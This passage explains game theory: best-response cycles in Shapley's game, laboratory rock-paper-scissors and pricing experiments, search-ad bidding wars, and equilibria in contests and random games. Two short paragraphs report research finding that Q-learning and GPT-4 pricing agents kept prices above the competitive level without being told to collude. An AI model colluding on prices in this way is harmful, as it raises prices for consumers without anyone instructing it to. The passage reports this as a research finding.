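In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game in which fictitious play never settles. Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2. Player 2 earns 1 by choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. All other payoffs are zero. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number one third of the time.

If both start with 1 and again stick with their last choice when indifferent, play goes as follows:

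| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | player 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | player 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | player 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | player 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | player 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | player 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 29 | player 1 |

Player 2 keeps moving to the number that beats player 1's, and player 1 keeps following. Each run between moves is longer than the one before, because the new evidence has to outweigh a longer history. The runs lengthen by a factor that approaches about 1.466, so each full cycle eventually lasts almost ten times as long as the last.

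In matching pennies, runs grow too slowly to stop the frequencies from settling, but in Shapley's game the latest completed run always makes up about 32% of the history. Each number's share of a player's past choices therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. Shapley showed that neither the tie-breaking rule nor alternating moves would change this.

As the players cycle, each one's long-run average payoff moves between 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. The average is higher because one player or the other earns 1 in every round of the cycle, whereas in equilibrium both earn nothing one third of the time.

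### Chaos and the limits of learning

The cycle in Shapley's game repeats in the same order, but van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, found chaotic behaviour in a family of games that generalises Shapley's. In these games, players can dither between strategies without a regular pattern. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that two players with three options each are enough for chaos. They prove that a broad class of smooth learning rules cannot produce chaos if each player has two options and responds to at most one other player. The ring of people who want to wear a different colour from their neighbour meets this condition, whatever its size.

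Learning can also lead players to abandon every strategy used in an equilibrium. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, constructed a symmetric game with six strategies and a single equilibrium, which mixes three of them equally. When a population continuously moves towards its best response, those three strategies die out from almost every starting point, and the population cycles among the other three. Small changes in the payoffs do not alter this result.

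In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that if players do not know each other's payoffs, no smooth, deterministic rule based only on current play leads them to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This holds even if they know their own payoffs and see what everyone does. Lack of information may therefore keep players from finding an equilibrium even when one exists.

In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018) showed that players without a common timetable can oscillate indefinitely even when they react to several of their opponents' recent moves instead of only the latest. This can happen whenever play could settle on more than one outcome, even if everyone keeps getting a turn. The proof shows that, while the outcome is still open, any given player can always be given a turn in a way that keeps it open.

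Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, gave examples in which players who would all benefit from coordinating never do so under fictitious play. If the players gradually forget the past and occasionally choose at random, they do coordinate in the long run.

### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

Viossat describes how a population playing rock-paper-scissors moves under continuous best responses. The outcome depends on two products: the three amounts by which winning payoffs exceed the payoff from a tie, multiplied together, and the three amounts by which losing payoffs fall short of it, multiplied together. The population spirals in to the mixed equilibrium if the product for wins is larger, and approaches a triangular cycle named after Shapley if the product for losses is larger.

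Cason, Friedman and Hopkins tested this in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013) with 11 groups of eight students. In the stable game, a win paid 60 or 30 more than a tie, and a loss paid 12 or 6 less. The unstable game swapped the sizes of these gains and losses. The equilibrium in both games was 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Each player faced the average choice of the whole group, and a coloured map showed which mixtures of the three strategies currently paid most.

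The experiment also varied the timing. In one treatment, players could change their mixture at any moment, but the mixture shifted gradually, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. In another, changes took effect at once. In the rest, all players moved simultaneously every nine seconds.

The cycles were clearest when players changed strategies gradually, with about a dozen in a typical three-minute period. When the researchers reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other, the cycles reversed direction too. Instant changes made the cycles faster and more jagged. The swings were larger in the unstable game, as predicted, but they persisted in the stable game, where the group should have approached equilibrium.

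The average over the cycle predicted play better than the equilibrium did. In the unstable game, the theoretical cycle averages 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors, with a payoff of 51.1, compared with 48 at the equilibrium. In all four timing treatments, players chose paper more often than the equilibrium share of 25%, and they earned between 49.1 and 50.7.

These players could see the best response on the screen, and the group cycled in the right direction, but the cycles were smaller than exact best responses would produce. Cason and colleagues found that the size of the cycles fitted a model in which players best-respond with errors.

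The evidence for cycles is less clear when everyone moves at once. With this timing, Cason and colleagues found clear cycles in the unstable game but not in the stable one. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrected two mathematical errors in their method of counting cycles and reported significant cycles in every treatment with simultaneous moves.

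Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) added a fourth strategy called Dumb, which players use half the time in equilibrium but never in a best-response cycle. They had 12 groups of 12 people play in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. When the stakes were high and the game was unstable, average play was slightly closer to the average of the theoretical cycle than to the equilibrium, but the data were noisy and the researchers reported no evidence of cycles. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* kept the same pairs together and found strong cycles, even though average play was close to equilibrium. Those cycles are less direct evidence of best responses, because people who meet repeatedly may try to anticipate each other.

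### Price cycles in the laboratory

Experiments have tested Edgeworth's capacity-limited market directly. Fonseca and Normann (2013) review a 1994 experiment by Jamie Brown Kruse and colleagues. The experiment found some support for the mixed equilibrium, collusion and competitive pricing. If they had to choose a single theory to explain the data, they would choose the Edgeworth cycle.

Prices can cycle even without capacity limits if buyers do not see every price. A seller can then always return to a high price and sell to buyers who saw no other offer. Cason and Friedman (2000), in *Buyer Search and Price Dispersion*, ran 18 sessions of such a market. Sellers posted prices at the same time, and each buyer saw one or two of them and could pay to search again.

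Cason, Friedman and Wagener (2005), in *The dynamics of price dispersion, or Edgeworth variations*, reexamined these data and found a significant cycle. Prices bunched in a range that drifted down to the lowest level used in equilibrium, then jumped back up. A mixture of two models fit the data best, one in which sellers take small steps that raise their profit and one in which they play best responses with errors. The evidence was limited because a typical run of 30 rounds contained only one or two complete cycles.

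Continuous pricing gave much more data. In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020), 233 people acted as sellers in 39 markets, nearly all with six sellers, and could change their prices at any time by moving a slider. In one version, two thirds of the simulated buyers saw one price and one third saw two. The equilibrium prices then run from 0.90 to 1.80, and theory predicts that learning will not reach the equilibrium. In a second version, buyers saw one, two or three prices in proportions that should make the equilibrium stable.

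The researchers tracked the median price and the spread between prices. In a best-response cycle, prices fall and bunch together, then a few sellers jump to the top of the price range, the spread widens, and the others follow. In the unstable version with full information and fast price changes, the market completed this cycle in the predicted direction about 8.3 times per period and moved the opposite way about twice. Cycles also persisted in the stable version but were 15% to 40% smaller.

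The market-wide cycle came from individual sellers who followed their best responses only loosely. When the best response was above their current price, 61% of their price changes were upward, and when it was below, 58% were downward. Random changes would have gone in the right direction half the time. Sellers were slower to cut prices than to raise them, perhaps because a small cut loses money unless it takes the seller below a rival. They also tended to stop short of the best response.

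Average prices still came close to the equilibrium. In the stable version with full information, the median was about 1.48, as predicted. In the unstable version it was about 1.33, compared with a prediction of 1.20. Cason and colleagues compare this to a driver on a ring road, whose average position is in the city centre even though the driver never goes there. All sellers in a market had the same costs and opportunities, so these cycles did not depend on inequality. Nine of the markets used business professionals, many of whom had set prices at work. Their cycles were less regular, but the main results held.

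### Bids for search advertisements

Advertisers produced some of the clearest cycles outside the laboratory. In the early 2000s, Overture sold places beside search results to the highest bidders, who paid their own bid for each click and could change it at any time. Edelman and Ostrovsky (*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, 2007) examined all the bids in 1,000 of its top markets from June 2002 to June 2003. In most of them, bids repeatedly rose gradually and then dropped suddenly.

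In one example, advertiser A values a click at $0.60 and advertiser B values it at $0.80. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until B bids $0.61. A then drops to the minimum of $0.05, because it will be in second place anyway. B lowers its bid to $0.06, which is enough to stay on top, and the bidding starts again. As in the unequal contest, the player with less at stake gives up first and the other then cuts back.

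Much of this bidding was automatic. Advertisers could enter their maximum price per click into Overture's software, which raised their bid by a cent whenever that won a higher place. Once the price passed the maximum, it cut the bid to a cent above the next competitor's.

This is close to, but not exactly, a best response. Edelman and Ostrovsky assume that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place. In second place at the minimum bid, the first advertiser earns 0.777 × (0.60 − 0.05), or about $0.43, for every click that first place would bring. First place at a bid of b earns 0.60 − b, so it is better only if b is below about $0.17. An advertiser playing best responses would therefore stop competing for first place at around $0.17. Software with a maximum of $0.60 keeps bidding well above that, so it produces the same sawtooth pattern with higher peaks.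 An advertiser who understood this could have entered a lower maximum.

During the cycle, the advertiser who valued first place most held it only about half the time. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from an auction that charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from others, which gives advertisers no reason to misstate what a click is worth to them. They estimated that revenue would have been at least 7% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third lower on average across all keywords.

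By 2005, Google and Yahoo!, which had bought Overture, were using rules closer to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the next-highest bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten search terms about every seven minutes for almost two weeks. When a new advertiser reached the top, it stayed there for 14 minutes or less half the time. Bidders were evidently still reacting to each other, but we can't tell from rankings alone whether they were playing best responses.

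### Pricing algorithms

Software can also learn to cycle without being programmed to undercut. In 2021, Timo Klein published simulations of two sellers who took turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. Each used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much profit a choice will eventually bring. With only a few possible prices, the algorithms often learned to hold a constant price above the competitive level. As the number of possible prices grew, they more often learned cycles in which prices fell step by step and then jumped back up, with average prices still above the competitive level.

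These algorithms took future profits into account, as the firms in Maskin and Tirole's model do, so they were not playing best responses in the narrow sense used for Edgeworth's cycle.

Sellers run by language models can keep prices high without a comparable cycle. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, so the agents were not simply calculating the most profitable reply to a rival's latest price.

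## Is inequality between players itself the cause?

Inequality between players is not the cause by itself, since the players in rock-paper-scissors are equal and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Equality does guarantee one in some kinds of game, such as symmetric games with two choices for each player. Among large games with random payoffs, about 22% of symmetric games have no pure-strategy equilibrium, compared with 37% of games in which the two players' payoffs are unrelated. In some contests, a wide gap between the players creates a pure-strategy equilibrium that equal players lack.

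### Equal players with two choices

In a symmetric game, the same rule sets every player's payoff, which depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others make each choice. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) showed that such a game always has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player has two choices, however many players there are.

To prove this, call the choices A and B, and let d(k) be what one of the n players gains by choosing A instead of B when k of the others choose A. If d(0) ≤ 0, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium. If d(n − 1) ≥ 0, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium. Otherwise d starts above zero and ends below it, so for some k, d(k − 1) ≥ 0 and d(k) ≤ 0. If exactly k players choose A, each of them sees k − 1 others on A and each player on B sees k, so no player gains by switching.

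The result depends on a strict definition of equality. The three people in a ring who each want a different colour from their neighbour are in identical positions and have two choices each, but their game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Each person's payoff depends on which colour one particular neighbour chooses, not just on how many people choose each colour. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) gives another three-player example. It also treats matching pennies as symmetric in a looser sense, because swapping the labels of one player's heads and tails turns the player who wants to match into the one who wants to differ.

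### Equal players with a range of choices

If choices form a continuous range, symmetry does not guarantee an equilibrium, but it makes one easier to prove. Michael Baye, Guoqiang Tian and Jianxin Zhou published the main theorem in 1993. Let U(w, z) be the payoff of a player who chooses w while everyone else chooses z. The theorem requires this function to be the same for every player, and the shared set of choices to be compact and convex. It adds two conditions:

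- **No gains in both directions.** For any finite list of choices with average z, at least one choice on the list earns no more than z does when everyone else chooses z. If choices are single numbers, this means that a player who starts from a common choice can't gain both by going higher and by going lower.
- **A better reply that survives small common shifts.** If everyone choosing z is not an equilibrium, some choice w satisfies U(w, z′) > U(z′, z′) for every z′ close to z.

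The game then has an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same choice. These conditions apply only to cases where everyone starts from the same choice, whereas better-reply security has to hold at every combination of choices. Reny explains that the proof is simpler because there is effectively only one payoff function, so the proof need not relate different players' better replies to each other.

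Bertrand's price game with equal costs shows the advantage of the theorem for symmetric games. The game fails Nessah and Tian's condition because of prices that are almost tied, which the theorem doesn't require checking. If both sellers charge the same price, at any level close to 0.40, either would gain by charging 0.39 instead.

Equal sellers with limited capacity can still fail the first condition. Suppose two sellers can each supply 0.35 units. Their total capacity of 0.7 is above 2/3, the level beyond which even equal sellers have no pure-strategy equilibrium. At a common price of 0.301, each earns 0.1052. A seller could earn about 0.1053 by charging slightly less, or 0.1056 by raising its price to 0.325. The theorem does not apply because a seller can gain by either lowering or raising its price.

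### Rock-paper-scissors

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, proved that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices lacks a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when every choice loses to some other choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one choice never loses, both players choosing it is an equilibrium, because neither can get more than a draw by switching. If every choice can lose, then in any pair of choices at least one player is not winning, and that player can win by switching to whatever beats the other's choice.

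Equal players with only two choices, A and B, cannot cycle, because if A beats B, B cannot beat A. With three or more choices, the chance that one is unbeaten falls quickly. If each choice is equally likely to win or lose against each other one, the probability that one of n choices beats all the rest is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75% for three choices and about 2% for ten. Although 2% is about 180 times the chance for unequal players in a random zero-sum game with ten choices each, it is still small.

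Symmetry matters more if the choices have a natural order. Duersch and colleagues show that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has a pure-strategy equilibrium whenever each player's payoff has a single peak against every choice of the opponent. This guarantee does not extend to unequal players. Matching pennies meets the single-peak condition, because a payoff over only two choices cannot fall and then rise, but it has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

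In the election with three positions, equal candidates settle in the centre, but a small lead for one of them removes the pure-strategy equilibrium.

### Making unequal players equal

A coin toss can make any two players equal without creating a pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose two people in the inspection game toss a coin to decide who will be the employer, and each commits to a plan before the toss, such as "inspect if I am the employer, shirk if I am the worker". The two are now interchangeable and have four plans each.

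There is still no pure-strategy equilibrium. If there were, one person's plan as employer and the other's plan as worker would be best responses to each other, and the original game has no such pair. Reny uses a similar construction and the theorem of Baye, Tian and Zhou to derive a theorem about mixed equilibria between unequal players.

The best-response cycle in the inspection game comes from the game's two roles, so it remains even when each person has the same chance of ending up in either role.

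### How often random games lack an equilibrium

Random games give a rough idea of how much symmetry matters when the payoffs have no other structure. Karelas and colleagues compare five kinds of two-player game in which each player has n choices. The chance of having no pure-strategy equilibrium is:

| How the payoffs are related | Two choices each | Very many choices each |
|---|---|---|
| **Common interest:** both players get the same payoff | 0% | 0% |
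| **Symmetric:** swapping the players' choices swaps their payoffs | 0% | 22% |
| **Independent:** the payoffs are unrelated | 12.5% | 37% |
| **Antisymmetric:** the players rank the same situations in opposite orders | 50% | 37% |
| **Zero-sum:** one player's gain is the other's loss | 33% | 100% |

The figures for many choices follow from counting the cells of the payoff table that are equilibria.

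When payoffs are independent, each cell of an n×n game has probability 1/n² of being an equilibrium, because each player's choice must be the best of n. There are n² cells, so the average number of equilibria is 1. When many unlikely events are almost independent, the number that occur approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance that none occur is e^(−m), so the chance of no equilibrium here is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

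When payoffs are symmetric, two players who make the same choice face the same comparison, so that cell is an equilibrium with probability 1/n instead of 1/n². The n cells of this kind contribute one equilibrium on average. The other cells form n(n − 1)/2 mirror-image pairs, because if (a, b) is an equilibrium, so is (b, a). Both cells in a pair are equilibria with probability 1/n², which gives about half a pair on average. The chance that the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore e⁻¹ × e^(−1/2), or 22%.

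In a zero-sum game, player 1's payoff at an equilibrium must be higher than the other n − 1 payoffs in its column and lower than the other n − 1 in its row. The probability that the 2n − 1 payoffs in a given cell's row and column are ordered this way is ((n − 1)!)²/(2n − 1)!. This shrinks so quickly as n grows that there is almost no chance of an equilibrium, even with n² cells.

When the players have common interests, the cell with the highest payoff in the whole table is always an equilibrium. If each player has n choices, there are n²/(2n − 1) equilibria on average, or about five when n is ten.

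Conflict between the players' interests therefore matters more than inequality. In an antisymmetric game, if player 1 gets 5 from choosing a against b, player 2 gets −5 from choosing a against b. When each player has two choices, such a game is four times as likely to lack a pure-strategy equilibrium as a game with unrelated payoffs, but with many choices the difference disappears. In a zero-sum game with many choices, where the players' interests conflict over every outcome, a pure-strategy equilibrium almost never exists.

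When payoffs are independent, both players' payoffs still come from the same distribution, so neither player has a systematic advantage, higher stakes or more capacity. Independent payoffs therefore do not model extreme inequality. The comparison of 22% with 37% is between players whose payoffs mirror each other exactly and players whose payoffs are unrelated, so it does not measure the effect of a widening gap in stakes. Random payoffs also lack the structure of a contest or a price war, where similar choices usually earn similar payoffs.

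### How many cycles there are

In a large random game, alternating best responses can end in only a few equilibria or cycles. Karelas and colleagues count equilibria as the shortest cycles and find that a game with n choices per player has, on average, about ½ ln n cycles if payoffs are independent, antisymmetric or zero-sum, and about ¾ ln n if they are symmetric. With independent payoffs, giving each player 100 times as many choices adds only about 2.3 cycles. The longest cycle typically involves on the order of √n choices per player.

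Symmetry between the players also makes four-step loops less likely and six-step loops more likely. The chance of at least one four-step loop, like the one in the inspection game, is 39% in a large game with independent payoffs and 22% in a large symmetric game. For six-step loops, the chance is 28% with independent payoffs and 39% with symmetry. The six-step loops include the rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which both players go through the same three choices.

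A game may have an equilibrium that play reaches from only a few starting points. In games that have an equilibrium, players with 100 choices each and independent payoffs who take turns find one only a little more than a quarter of the time. Heinrich and colleagues show that play is about as likely to end at an equilibrium as in a cycle of any given short length.

Players can reach an equilibrium more often if they don't always choose their best response. Karelas and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ben Amiet and colleagues for large two-player games with independent payoffs. If players switch to any choice that improves their payoff, not necessarily the best one, they almost always reach an equilibrium when one exists. Some common interest also helps players reach an equilibrium. Hlafo Alfie Mimun, Matteo Quattropani and Marco Scarsini studied games in which the two players' payoffs are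 equal with probability p and independent otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, alternating best responses almost always reach an equilibrium once the number of choices is large enough.

With more than two players, the order of moves can matter more than whether an equilibrium exists. Heinrich and colleagues prove that in large random games, players who move in a fixed order almost never reach an equilibrium. If the next player to move is chosen at random, they almost always reach one if one exists. The second result is proved for players with two choices each, and simulations suggest it also holds for players with more.

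### A contest that equal players cannot settle

*A Nested Contest* describes a contest in which greater inequality restores the equilibrium. Two players spend effort to win a prize without knowing which of two judges will decide. With probability λ, a precise judge decides and always picks the player who spent more effort. Otherwise, a judge who makes mistakes decides, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, as in a Tullock contest with r = 1. The paper compares this to figure skating after 2002, when only some of the judges' marks counted and the skaters did not know whose.

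Equal players have no pure-strategy equilibrium, however small λ is. If their efforts are the same, either can win the precise judge's decision by increasing its effort slightly. If their efforts differ, at least one can gain by adjusting its effort slightly to do better with the other judge, without changing the precise judge's decision.

Now suppose that the prize is worth 1 to the strong player and ω to the weak one. In the only candidate for an equilibrium, both spend what they would in the Tullock contest, multiplied by 1 − λ. The strong player spends more and always wins over the precise judge. The weak player's most tempting alternative is to spend just enough to overtake. This doesn't pay if

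λ ≤ (1 − ω)² / (3 + 2ω + 3ω²).

For λ = 0.1, the condition holds if ω is at most about 0.36. At ω = 0.5, the strong player would spend 0.2 and the weak one 0.1. The weak player would earn 0.05 but could earn almost 0.075 by spending slightly more than 0.2, so the candidate is not an equilibrium. At ω = 0.3, the weak player earns 0.014 at the candidate and only about 0.005 by overtaking, so it stays there even though the precise judge will choose its rival. The right-hand side of the condition is always below 1/3, so no gap between the players is wide enough to satisfy it if the precise judge decides at least a third of the time.

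### One-sided submission

Jack Hirshleifer proposed a model of military conflict in 1989 in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, not on their ratio. In its simplest form, the strong side wins with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x₁ − x₂))),

and its payoff is V₁p₁ − x₁, where V₁ is its stake. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by at most 1/4, so a side with a stake of 4 or less never spends anything. If both stakes are that low, neither side spends anything, and this is an equilibrium.

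Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out the equilibria for all pairs of stakes. A side with a stake above 4 spends a positive amount even if its rival spends nothing. As the rival spends more, it raises its own effort by the same amount, until competing is no longer worthwhile and its effort drops to zero. For a weak side with a stake of 5, this happens when the strong side spends more than about 2.12. The table shows what happens if the strong side spends whatever is best against an absent rival:

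| Strong side's stake | Its effort against an absent rival | Weak side's payoff if it stays out | Weak side's payoff if it competes | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.69 | no |
| 8 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | no |
| 12 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 | yes |

The sides cycle even when their stakes are equal, at 5 each. One spends 0.96, the other responds with 1.92, and the first raises its spending to 2.89. The second then quits, and the first returns to 0.96. A pure-strategy equilibrium appears once the strong side's stake exceeds about 10.4, roughly twice the weak side's. The weak side then submits, even though it would fight a less committed opponent.

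At a stake of 8, the game has a semi-mixed equilibrium, which Ewerhart calls insurgency. The strong side always makes an effort of 2.12, while the weak side attacks with an effort of 3.08 about 28% of the time and otherwise makes no effort.

### Why withdrawal is stable in one contest and not in another

A weak player who has withdrawn stays out if the strong player's best response to the withdrawal still deters entry. In Hirshleifer's contest, a player who spends nothing can still win, so the strong player has a reason to keep spending after the weak player withdraws. In a Tullock contest, any positive amount beats a rival who spends nothing, so the strong player cuts back and the weak player returns, however wide the gap in stakes.

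The composite response shows the same difference. When the strong side's stake is 8 or 12, its composite response jumps down at 2.12, where the weak side gives up. With a stake of 8, it falls across the diagonal to 1.76, and there is no equilibrium. With a stake of 12, it falls only to 2.29, which is still above the diagonal, and the graph then meets the diagonal at an equilibrium of 2.29.

An irreversible commitment by the strong player would have the same effect in a Tullock contest. At r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, if the strong player had to spend at least 0.27, its best response to a rival that spends nothing would be to spend 0.27, which is enough to keep the weak player out.

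An election has a pure-strategy equilibrium for a related reason when the favourite's lead is overwhelming. The favourite always wins from the centre, so neither candidate can gain by moving.

### Handicaps

An organiser can also change how unequal the players are by weighting their efforts differently. Suppose a Tullock contest counts only a fraction h of the strong firm's spending. The strong firm then has to spend 1/h times as much for the same effect, which changes its behaviour in the same way as multiplying its stake by h. If h = ω, the firms behave as if their stakes were equal, and a pure-strategy equilibrium exists for every r up to 2.

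At r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, counting only half of the strong firm's spending (h = 0.5) gives both firms an equal chance of winning. The strong firm then spends 0.375 and the weak one 0.1875, for a total of about 0.56, compared with an average of 0.40 without the handicap. Any h from about 0.32 to 0.79 restores the equilibrium, because each firm needs at least a one-third chance of winning to stay in the contest. In the three-position election, however, only an exact correction brings both candidates back to the centre, because any remaining lead still decides ties.

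Handicaps also change which contest an organiser should choose. Without a handicap, total spending at ω = 0.5 peaks at r = 1.38 and then falls. Ewerhart proved in 2017 that an organiser who wants to maximise total spending and can weight the players' efforts always prefers a more accurate contest, meaning a higher r. With h = ω, total spending rises from 0.375 at r = 1 to 0.75 at r = 2.

In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied players who do not know at first how much the prize is worth. They found that total effort is highest when both players get the same information and the scoring rule offsets their initial inequality. The best design can differ if the organiser has another aim.

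In Hirshleifer's contest, the same kind of handicap can remove an equilibrium. With stakes of 12 and 5, there is an equilibrium in which the weak side submits. If only 5/12 of the strong side's effort counts, the two sides behave like equals with a stake of 5, and they have no pure-strategy equilibrium.
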